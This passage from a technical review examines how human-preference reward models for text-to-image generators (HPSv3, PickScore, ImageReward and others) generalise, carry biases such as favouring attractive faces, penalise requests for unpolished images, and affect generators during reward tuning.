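If 60% of people would choose one image over another, a single annotator's label goes against the majority 40% of the time. Asking many people and keeping only the clear results removes most of these labels, so the network has fewer accidental choices to fit.

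Filtering for agreement removes the record of disagreement. Suppose that three quarters of people prefer vivid pictures and a quarter prefer muted ones, that nine people judge each pair, and that a pair survives if at least eight of them agree. About 30% of the pairs survive with the vivid image as the winner, but only about 0.01% survive with the muted one as the winner, so the minority preference almost disappears from the labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the original votes would learn a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, but almost nothing in the filtered labels would stop that difference from growing. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper against tuning every generator to one universal taste, argues that unconventional preferences would appear in exactly the disagreement that HPD v3 discards.

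Strict filtering for annotator agreement also leaves mostly pairs with an obvious winner. In HPD v2, two annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when they compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A reward for a strong generator has to rank images that are much closer in quality than most of the pairs that remain.

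Keeping the vote counts in a dataset can avoid most of this information loss. The Bradley-Terry loss works with a target of 0.75 as well as a target of 1, and Kirstain and colleagues already use 0.5 for ties.

### Accuracy outside the training data

A preference model is reliable only on images and prompts similar to those it was trained on, because many different scoring rules can fit the same choices. For example, the sharper image of every pair in a dataset might also have stronger colours, and people might always choose it. A rule that scores sharpness and a rule that scores colour would then both predict every choice, and the data couldn't show which one is right. Both rules would work equally well on more images from the same generators.

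Labels on older generators are weak evidence about newer ones. Suppose a newer generator makes every image sharp. The sharpness rule gives all of them the same score, but the colour rule still gives higher scores to stronger colours, even though nobody compared two equally sharp images.

In the most direct test of this, Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 network separately on each of three older datasets and on the full mixture used for the final model. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each version predicted on four test sets.

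| Training data | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPD v2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| Full mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Of the three versions trained on older datasets, the one trained on the matching data does best on each older test set. Its lead is about six points on Pick-a-Pic and about two on HPD v2. On HPD v3, which includes images from newer generators, all three versions get about a third or more of the choices wrong, even though the filtering should have made those choices fairly clear.

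The training mixture in the last row also contains 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageRewardDB, so the row is not a fair test of HPD v3's own data. For the same reason, the model's good results on the Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB test sets do not show that it generalises to unfamiliar data. The ten-point gain on HPD v3 may also come partly from learning the habits of that dataset's annotators.

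Newer data alone was not enough either. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP-H under the same conditions as the final model, it reached only 63.5% on HPD v3, no better than the large network trained on old data. A developer who adds pairs from a new generator may therefore also need a larger preference model to benefit from them.

Published scores show a similar pattern. In the next table, the first two columns come from Wu and colleagues, except for the MPS figures. Those and all the other figures come from Ma and colleagues.

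| Score | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| Aesthetic score | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| Agreement between two people | 65.3 | 78.1 | — |

HPD v2's test set is easy, so unfamiliar images don't explain the whole drop in accuracy from HPD v2 to HPD v3. The set includes images from several weak generators, and even the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, predicts 76.8% of choices correctly. HPSv2 predicts 98.8% of choices between GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but 72.0% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Small differences between papers also mean little, because reported results vary even for the same model and dataset. For ImageReward on HPD v2, Zhang and colleagues report 70.6% and Wu and colleagues report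 74.0%.

CLIP scores 48.6% on HPD v3, slightly worse than chance. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP scores match human preference less well as generators improve. Prompt length may also contribute, because many HPD v3 prompts are machine-written captions of photographs and CLIP can process only 77 tokens (words or parts of words).

HPSv2's test set also includes images from five generators that were not in its training set, and the model's accuracy on these varied widely. It predicted 88.0% of choices between GLIDE and VQ-Diffusion, but only 51.5% between VQ-Diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP. People found that last comparison difficult too, but two people still agreed 65.3% of the time, which is more often than chance. VQGAN+CLIP repeatedly adjusts an image to raise its CLIP similarity to the prompt. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so it may overrate these images. However, it did much better on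 most comparisons with FuseDream, which also optimises CLIP similarity.

Older scores are still useful for ranking whole generators. Across 11 generators, Ma and colleagues found rank correlations with human judgement of 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.81 for PickScore, compared with 0.30 for CLIP. Averaging over thousands of images cancels many individual errors, and the generators differed widely, from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX.1-dev. Tuning depends on differences between single images, where the same scores are much weaker.

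The best check for a particular project is a small test on its own images. A developer can use the base model to generate pairs of images from real users' prompts, ask people which image in each pair they prefer, and measure how often the preference model agrees. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the margin of error is about five points either way, which is small enough to tell a useful score from one close to chance.

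### Effects on unrelated prompts

Besides having gaps that make scores unreliable, a preference dataset can contain material that affects images where nobody wants it. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2. After tuning on PickScore, they saw more sexual and other "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, even when the prompts were innocuous. They trace this to the many NSFW prompts in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues had banned users and blocked listed phrases, but they acknowledge that some NSFW material remained.

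The explanation is plausible because people who ask for a sexual picture will often choose the more explicit of two images, so a network trained on their choices can learn to score explicit features higher. It may do so even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Jena and colleagues used prompts from Pick-a-Pic to tune on both rewards, so the tuning prompts alone can't explain the difference. But they report no counts. The two datasets also differ in who made the choices, so the cause could be the users' tastes as well as their prompts.

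Wu and colleagues screened HPD v2's prompts more strictly, dropping those that an automatic classifier rated above a threshold and then applying DALL·E 2's safety check. Developers can screen Pick-a-Pic similarly before training on it. They can test whether the screening worked by counting the explicit images the model generates from a fixed set of ordinary prompts before and after tuning.

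## Deciding whose taste to train on

Screening can remove explicit images from a preference dataset, but it leaves in the tastes that most annotators share, such as a taste for attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced this taste from people's rankings into preference models and then into generated images.

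### How people ranked faces

The researchers recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every picture as AI-generated, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked, from 0 to 100.

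The main test compared only the two photographs in each set. Both showed a real person and neither had a "blurry" label in the collection, so fidelity gave little reason to rank one above the other. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences. These averages were mostly positive, meaning that participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher, both when they ranked by fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when they ranked by aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The difference was larger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). Trustworthy-looking faces also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity had no clear effect.

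These p-values show that an effect probably exists, but they don't measure its size. The comparison of the two wordings splits only 47 people into two groups, so it is modest evidence that wording matters. Participants also rated the faces after ranking them, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just placed it first.

Ranking the image with the most attractive face first is a correct answer when people are asked for their aesthetic preference, but it is a bias when they are asked to rank by fidelity. In the second case, a developer who treats the ranking as a judgement of image quality will be misled.

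### How preference models score faces

Mannering and colleagues then tested whether preference models had learned the same taste. They used an editing network to change one attribute at a time, such as age or hair colour, by varying amounts in 100 CelebA-HQ photographs. Four edits of each of 40 attributes per photograph gave 16,000 pictures. They scored every picture against the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the strength of the edit. The table lists the three strongest correlations for each score. HPSv2.1 is a later release of HPSv2.

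| Score | Strongest correlations |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive 0.68, chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | Attractive 0.64, young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive 0.52, oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | Attractive 0.49, pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34, bushy eyebrows 0.32 |
| Aesthetic score | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35, earrings 0.34 |
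| CLIP score | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33, lipstick −0.31 |

Attractiveness ranks first for four of the five preference models and fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. Giving each picture a more specific caption, written by a language model, removed ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness and generally weakened the other models' correlations without removing them. Several of these models started as copies of CLIP, which shows no such preference, so training on human choices probably introduced it.

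The annotators' instructions may explain why ImageReward differs. Its annotators described and rated each image, then ranked the images by match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic's users clicked the image they preferred. But ImageReward also uses a different network and different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

Mannering and colleagues use the aesthetic score as a control on the grounds that it did not learn from human preference data, and they see no clear pattern in its correlations. The control is imperfect because LAION fitted the score to people's ratings. The correlations may also have a pattern, since earrings and arched eyebrows (0.32) raise the score and a moustache lowers it (−0.31), which suggests that pictures of women score higher. Mannering and colleagues summarise an audit by Taylor and colleagues, which found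 that the score is systematically higher for images of women than for images of men and LGBTQ+ people.

Krea, which makes image generators, reported a similar bias in a 2025 post, *Releasing Open Weights for FLUX.1 Krea*. The company found that the LAION model favoured women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images, according to passages quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), a blog post about the release. Developers often use the model's scores to select training images, so a generator may have these biases before anyone tunes it.

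In the editing experiment, an edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its skin texture or sharpness, and the preference model might be responding to those changes instead. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only model in the group whose training data included photographs. In two collections with attractiveness labels, attractiveness had a correlation of 0.35 with the HPSv3 score, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation in the scores. They also fitted a regression that drops the weakest predictors as a penalty increases. Attractiveness stayed in the regression up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

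### What tuning did to faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether this taste carries over to generated images by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore, both with the reward's gradient. They scored attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a network they had trained, whose predictions matched human labels 81% of the time. Average predicted attractiveness rose with training in both generators, and the faces became younger and more often female. The face generator also turned many non-white faces white. Some of the change was welcome, because tuning removed visible flaws too.

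They then asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, which raises a reward by adjusting the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Before the adjustment, PixArt-α followed the prompt, and its faces had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps of optimizing for HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input and the pictures now contradicted it. For SDXL-Turbo, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

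In a smaller run of 300 pictures, faces became more attractive as the reward rose, whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Of the faces whose apparent gender changed, 61 went from male to female and 3 from female to male.

Mannering and colleagues warn that preference tuning could remove a generator's ability to draw unattractive faces. The ReNO test shows which pictures the reward scores highly, and a generator tuned on the same reward would learn to produce them by default. The test can't show that the ability would be lost, because the generator can still draw unattractive faces when the noise adjustment is switched off.

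### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is to ask annotators about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference. This reduced the effect in the user study but did not remove it. Participants who took longer also showed less of the effect, though this result was not statistically significant. Neither changing the question nor slowing annotators down helps a developer who has to use an existing dataset.

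For existing preference models, Mannering and colleagues adjust the score after the fact. If S is the original score of a picture and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the new score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

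On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09. Small changes were enough because a correlation of 0.33 means that a linear relation with attractiveness accounts for only about 11% (0.33²) of the variation in scores. Across five generators and four preference models, correlations fell from between 0.07 and 0.35 to between −0.01 and 0.11.

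The correction depends on the attractiveness predictor, which reflects the judgements of the people who labelled its training photographs. The correction also ignores the prompt, so it would wrongly penalise an attractive face that the user had asked for. Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction separately for each generator and tested it on finished pictures, not as a reward. During tuning, a generator's pictures become less like those used for the fit. The generator might then learn to produce faces that the predictor wrongly rates as unattractive, which would raise the corrected score without improving the picture.

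### Prompts that ask for unpolished pictures

The conflict between HPSv2.1 and the word "unattractive" is one case of a wider problem that Guo and colleagues tested. They took 300 random captions from COCO Captions and 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, from the VisionReward dataset. For each caption, they sampled two to four of these qualities and had a language model rewrite the caption to describe an image that would be bad in those respects under VisionReward's guidelines. A caption about a skier, for example, became a request for a chaotic picture with heavy blur and noise.

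Ten generators then made one picture from each plain caption and one from each rewritten prompt. The preference models received the rewritten prompt and had to pick the picture that fitted it better. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, supplied the reference answers. Its judgements agreed well with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Score | Whose choices it learned from | Correct picks |
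|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users of a web application | 85.1% |
| HPS | Discord users | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Crowd workers | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Hired annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators and Midjourney users | 38.1% |

HPSv3 chose the wrong picture in about 62% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in about 43%, and PickScore in about 15%. The published accuracy and F1 figures together imply that the unpolished picture was the right answer in roughly 90% of pairs or more, so most of HPSv3's errors were choices of a polished picture that ignored the prompt.

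Guo and colleagues conclude that reward models do very badly at this task. That is fair for HPSv3 and HPSv2.1, but PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model that scored 85.3%. PickScore and HPS both learned from choices users made for their own purposes, and both beat every model trained mainly on paid judgements. A plausible explanation is that users who ask for a blurry picture have a reason to choose the blurry one, whereas the annotators for HPSv2 and HPSv3 were told not to judge only by how well a picture matched its prompt. There are too few models, and too many other differences between them, to confirm this.

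CLIP's result is the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found on ordinary prompts, where PickScore and ImageReward measured prompt match better than CLIP did. If a prompt asks for two dogs, people prefer the picture that shows two dogs, so training on their choices teaches a network something about prompt match. But people usually dislike murky light, so their choices teach the network to favour pictures without it even when the prompt asks for it. CLIP and human preference data therefore conflict most when users ask for something annotators usually dislike.

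Guo and colleagues also measured how much each generator changed its style when asked. They used HPSv3 to score both pictures against the plain caption. HPSv3 gives polished images higher scores, so a generator that follows the rewritten prompt should show a large drop in score.

| Generator | What it was tuned towards | Change in HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably already tuned for looks | −3.2 |
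| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | −1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | −2.8 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | −4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model in this comparison | −5.2 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Objects, counts, colours and positions | −4.9 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | PickScore | −2.8 |
| Nano Banana | A closed model from Google | −9.4 |

DanceFlux changed least, and in about 64% of cases its picture from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture from the plain caption. Adding the CLIP score to its reward did not prevent this. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore also made its pictures more polished, but did not significantly lower the number of prompts it succeeded on (p = 0.57). How much tuning harms prompt-following therefore depends on the reward and the training, and some tuned generators still follow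 most such requests.

The results were similar for emotions. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 picked the right face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. The generator DanceFlux likewise drew happy faces on request, but usually gave people a neutral or even cheerful expression when the prompt asked for a negative one.

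The gap was also large for photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures from a photography site, each with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or another unconventional quality. They then used Z-Image Turbo to generate a clean picture of the same subject for each one. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even when the prompt described the photograph's style. But the two sets differ in origin as well as style. Z-Image Turbo is preference-tuned, so part of the gap may come from HPSv3 giving higher scores to the look of such models' images.

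About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than most of the recent generators on its leaderboard, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Guo and colleagues argue that HPSv3 recognises what these paintings show but still gives them low scores. Their evidence is that BLIP matched the same paintings to their captions almost perfectly, but BLIP is a different network, so its result doesn't show that HPSv3 recognises them too.

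### A default that most people like

There is a good case for training on a general standard of taste. Many prompts don't mention style, so the generator has to choose one, and a look that most people like will disappoint the fewest users. Ba and colleagues' annotators preferred the model tuned on visual quality to its base model in 70.9% of comparisons, so abandoning such tuning would give up a large benefit. Preference tuning is also common. Mannering and colleagues counted at least ten preference-tuned models among the 18 open-weight models on the LMArena image leaderboard in August 2026.

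Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general preferences when the user hasn't asked for something different. Their rewritten prompts are extreme and machine-written, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often real users ask for anything similar. A developer whose users want product photographs might never encounter the problem.

Supporters of a general standard can also argue that blur and noise are technical flaws, which users rarely want. Guo and colleagues reply that only clarity, of their 12 qualities, could count as technical, and that photographers use blur deliberately to convey motion or mood. The experiments on faces raise a harder problem, because a user who types "a photo of a face" has expressed no wish about age, gender or race. The default therefore determines all three, and the fact that most people like a picture does not establish what the default should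 be.

### One deliberately chosen taste

In passages quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, Krea objects to averaging people's tastes at all. The company separates matters of taste from goals with a right answer, such as legible text, correct anatomy and images that match the prompt. Large and varied data helps with those goals, but Krea considers it "almost adversarial" to mix different preferences in matters of taste. Its example is one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model trained on both people's choices satisfies neither user, because it leans too little towards either style.

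Under the Bradley-Terry model, pooling preferences can give the highest score to a picture that neither group of annotators likes best. Suppose half of the annotators like fashion photographs, half like minimalist drawings, and a third picture is a compromise. The fashion enthusiasts choose the compromise over the photograph 18% of the time, and the minimalists do so 92% of the time, so together they choose it 55% of the time. If the preferences are symmetrical, the compromise also beats the drawing 55% of the time. A network trained on the pooled choices will then score the compromise highest, even though each group would choose its own favourite over it 82% of the time.

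The outcome changes if people like the compromise slightly less. With figures of 8% and 82%, it wins only 45% of its comparisons and scores below both favourites. The photograph also beats the compromise, 52% to 48%, if the original figures hold but 60% of the annotators are fashion enthusiasts. So pooling can produce a bland compromise, as Krea fears, or impose the taste of the larger group.

The prompt can prevent this if it specifies a style. If the second user requests a minimalist drawing, a preference model that properly accounts for the prompt can score drawings higher for that request and photographs higher for the first user's. Krea's argument is therefore strongest for prompts that leave the style open, and for models such as HPSv3 that often favor a different style from the one requested.

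Krea (2025) applied its view in FLUX.1 Krea, released in July 2025. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that public preference datasets often introduced symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. The team used its own preference data instead, and found that a carefully chosen set of under a million images worked better than larger, mixed ones. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* claims that people rate the model about as highly as the closed FLUX1.1 [pro], so by the developers' own account, training on a narrow taste did not make the model unpopular.

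Krea also followed prompts more closely than the other Flux models in Guo and colleagues' test. They suggest this may be because Krea's developers started from an earlier version that nobody had tuned for looks, and then tuned it lightly. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing one taste and how much came from less tuning.

How much a user likes such a model can also be independent of how well its pictures match the prompt. *the rise of opinionated models* compares pictures that FLUX.1 Krea and GPT-4.1 made from a detailed description of a cat on a cabinet. GPT-4.1's picture was "unquestionably more correct", but the author much preferred Krea's. This is one person's judgement, and a different user might reasonably have wanted the picture frame that the description mentioned.

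Choosing one taste still leaves out everyone who doesn't share it. In the later *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues criticise generators that offer a single polished default. They describe a model meant to cover many styles, which users reach through expanded prompts or reference images. They use aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor training images, not to select more of the high-scoring ones, because a filter may reject a picture that an artist deliberately made soft or blurred.

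### Giving the user's request priority

Guo and colleagues argue that an explicit request should override any general preference, because generators are tools and a tool should do what its user intends. They cite movements such as Expressionism and Dada, whose artists deliberately broke with accepted ideas of beauty and sometimes used ugliness as criticism. A reward that penalises ugliness makes such work harder to produce, even though the work is safe.

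Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) also worry about "reversed alignment", in which users adapt to the model. Someone who asks for grief or decay and keeps getting glossy pictures may stop asking. In the poster for the paper, they add that polished pictures may shape what the public expects, and that these expectations may then enter the next round of preference data. Both effects are plausible, but the experiments tested models and did not measure changes in people. In the poster, they call for more diverse annotators, openness about what a model is tuned towards, and a setting that lets users choose how strongly general preferences apply.

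Following explicit requests doesn't settle what to do when the user hasn't made one. One option is to learn each user's taste. *PIPE*, a method presented in 2026, treats a user's reward as a weighted sum of the rewards of K typical users:

r_u = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ_K r_K

Here r_k is the score that the k-th typical user would give a picture, and the weights λ are specific to each person. When someone compares two pictures, the Bradley-Terry formula depends on the weighted sum of the K score differences, so logistic regression can estimate that person's weights from their own choices. For example, one typical user might score the first picture 2 points higher than the second, while another scores it 2 points lower. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on these two users has a weighted difference of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and should choose the first picture about 77% of the time. A person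 with the weights reversed should choose it 23% of the time, so one pooled score could not represent both people.

The method won 66.2% of comparisons against SDXL without this tuning. This result does not show how much of the gain came from tuning to personal taste, since tuning on an average preference can also beat an untuned model. Each user must supply some choices before the weights reflect their taste, so a new user still needs a default.

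A developer can combine these approaches. Pooled data from many people suits anatomy, legible text and prompt match, where annotators are judging the same thing. For style, the developer can openly choose a default and let users override it in their prompts. Before tuning, it is worth checking that the reward doesn't penalize images that follow such prompts. The developer can use the base model to generate pairs like Guo and colleagues', with prompts for dark, plain, sad or unattractive subjects that real users might request. If the reward usually scores the conventional picture higher than the requested one, tuning on it will train the generator to ignore those requests.

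## What rises and what falls when a model is tuned on one score

Most of the generators in Guo and colleagues' test differed in more than their reward, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour came from the reward. This is easier to tell in a controlled run, where researchers tune copies of one base model on different rewards and track held-out scores. If a score falls in one copy but not in another, the reward is the likely cause.

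### One generator, three rewards

Hong and colleagues ran such a comparison on Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that can both interpret and generate images. It builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a text, instead of removing noise. They used reinforcement learning to tune the version with one billion parameters (1B) on three rewards separately:

- HPSv2, the preference model.
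- GDino (Grounding DINO), an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the picture.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

They planned about 3,000 training steps for each run, or three passes through the training prompts.

Tuning on a reward mostly raised its own score and the scores most like it. Tuning on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the GDino detector score and the ORM score. Tuning on GDino or ORM steadily raised those two scores but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of technical image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which rates quality and prompt match together, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

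The HPSv2 run's metrics also began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plot only the steps up to that point. A developer watching only HPSv2 would have seen steady improvement for about 40% of the planned run, while the generator was already getting worse at drawing the right objects.

### Better results on outside benchmarks

The same models do better on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, the correct picture for the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" shows mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture's consistency with the prompt, its realism and its aesthetics. The table also includes the prompt-match rating from LMM4LMM, a benchmark that uses fine-tuned language models as judges. Rows marked 7B are for the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

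| Model and reward | WISE consistency | WISE realism | WISE aesthetics | LMM4LMM prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, base model | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.506 |
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.507 |
| 1B, GDino | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.537 |
| 1B, ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| 7B, base model | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.521 |
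| 7B, GDino | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.557 |
| 7B, ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.556 |

Tuning the small model on HPSv2 raised all three WISE ratings, including consistency, even though the detector and ORM scores fell during training. Both results can hold because the detector checks for particular objects, while GPT-4o judges whether the whole picture shows what the prompt meant. For example, a generator can get worse at drawing two requested objects together and still draw a more recognisable mooncake.

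The quality of the base model probably matters too. The small model's pictures were poor to begin with, so tuning for attractive pictures could correct many faults. The larger model's pictures were better at the start, and tuning it on HPSv2 improved only aesthetics while lowering consistency, realism and the LMM4LMM rating. The benchmark also rated a single saved version of each model, so a version saved before the collapse could do well even though the run later failed.

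The gains on WISE mainly help developers with a weak base model. With a stronger one, the same reward made images look better but lowered every other score in the table.

GPT-4o's ratings also cast some doubt on the claim that GDino and ORM made pictures uglier. The aesthetic score fell during both runs, but GPT-4o rated the small model's aesthetics higher after each. Krea had found that LAION's aesthetic model gives higher scores to blurry backgrounds and soft textures, so a plain, sharp picture may lose points without looking worse. GPT-4o's ratings could also be wrong, and they are no substitute for asking people.

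### Tuning SDXL for beauty or for prompt match

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared three rewards on SDXL: MPS for overall preference, VQAScore for prompt match and VILA for beauty. VILA doesn't use the prompt. SDXL made 16 pictures for each of 100,000 DiffusionDB prompts. For each reward, the researchers used each prompt's highest-scoring picture as the preferred image and its lowest-scoring one as the rejected image. They trained for up to 10,000 steps and kept the version that most often beat the base model on validation prompts.

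They repeated this with three training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap between the two pictures without limit. IPO is a variant that aims for a fixed gap. CaPO, their own method, sets the target gap according to the difference between the two pictures' rewards. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the tuned model's picture scored higher than the base model's, so 50% means no change.

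| Reward | Method | Wins on MPS | Wins on VQAScore | Wins on VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | DPO | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| MPS | IPO | 56.8 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| MPS | CaPO | 61.1 | 49.7 | 64.9 |
| VQAScore | DPO | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| VQAScore | IPO | 53.1 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| VQAScore | CaPO | 55.5 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| VILA | DPO | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |
| VILA | IPO | 53.3 | 48.5 | 76.1 |
| VILA | CaPO | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 |

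Among the three DPO runs, tuning on VILA produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. The tuned model won 81.8% of comparisons on VILA but only 46.4% on VQAScore. Tuning on MPS, which, unlike VILA, takes the prompt into account, left VQAScore almost unchanged, with a win rate of 49.3%.

A win rate shows how often a score fell but not how far, so the losses behind the 46.4% could be tiny or serious. Lee and colleagues show one that any user would notice. When the prompt asks for a cat sitting on a box with a drawing of an elephant on it, the VILA-tuned model turns the whole picture into a drawing.

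All nine tuned models beat SDXL on VILA, whichever reward they were tuned on. Tuning on MPS raised VILA more than it raised MPS, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the importance of aesthetics in overall quality. VQAScore hardly moved even when it was the reward, perhaps because SDXL's average was already 0.826 out of 1.

In these runs, tuning for beauty reduced prompt match somewhat. The runs tuned on VQAScore showed no loss of beauty, but this is weak evidence because they changed prompt match so little. The aesthetic score did fall in Hong and colleagues' detector and ORM runs, which changed prompt match more. Gains in beauty don't always bring the same loss in prompt match, since CaPO won more often than DPO on VILA and lost almost nothing on VQAScore.

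Lee and colleagues also compared tuning on people's choices with tuning on a preference model's choices. Diffusion-DPO, trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic, raised SDXL's average VQAScore from 0.826 to 0.834. Ordinary DPO, trained on SDXL's own images ranked by PickScore, ended at 0.825. The two models had almost the same PickScore (22.71 and 22.74), so checking that score alone would have missed the difference. The models were also trained on different images, so the gap may not come entirely from replacing people with PickScore.

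### A collapse on CLIP, and three milder runs

Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo for 3,000 iterations by sending a reward's gradient back through the last three of eight sampling steps. When CLIP was the reward, the average aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18.

The model's images became less beautiful and also matched their prompts less well. Its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Its success rate fell from 99% to 38% on prompts for a single object and from 87% to 4% on prompts for two objects.

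Ba and colleagues label this run a crash and give no final CLIP score for it. The generator may have learned to make strange pictures that CLIP scores highly, or the training may have failed. Either way, the 1.1-point fall is weak evidence of how much beauty a successful CLIP-tuned model would lose.

Their runs on three preference models had much milder effects. The scores in the next table come from a different set of prompts, except for GenEval, which has its own. This is why the base model's aesthetic score is higher there.

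| Reward | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.277 | 22.03 | 0.955 | 0.340 | 6.56 | 0.69 |
| HPSv2 | 0.282 | 22.00 | 1.065 | 0.343 | 6.59 | 0.69 |
| PickScore | 0.277 | 22.72 | 1.106 | 0.332 | 6.92 | 0.66 |
| ImageReward | 0.279 | 22.02 | 1.056 | 0.340 | 6.57 | 0.70 |

Tuning on PickScore changed the generator most. It raised the aesthetic score by 0.37 and raised ImageReward more than tuning on ImageReward itself did. But the share of GenEval prompts with the right colour fell from 80% to 74%, and the share that gave each object its own colour fell from 55% to 48%. Tuning on the other two rewards did little measurable harm but changed the pictures little.

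The PickScore model had the highest aesthetic score of any model in these runs, but annotators preferred the model tuned on HP, the image-only score that Ba and colleagues designed. They chose the HP model over the PickScore model 61.7% of the time, although its aesthetic score was only 6.67.

### The same kind of reward, pushed further

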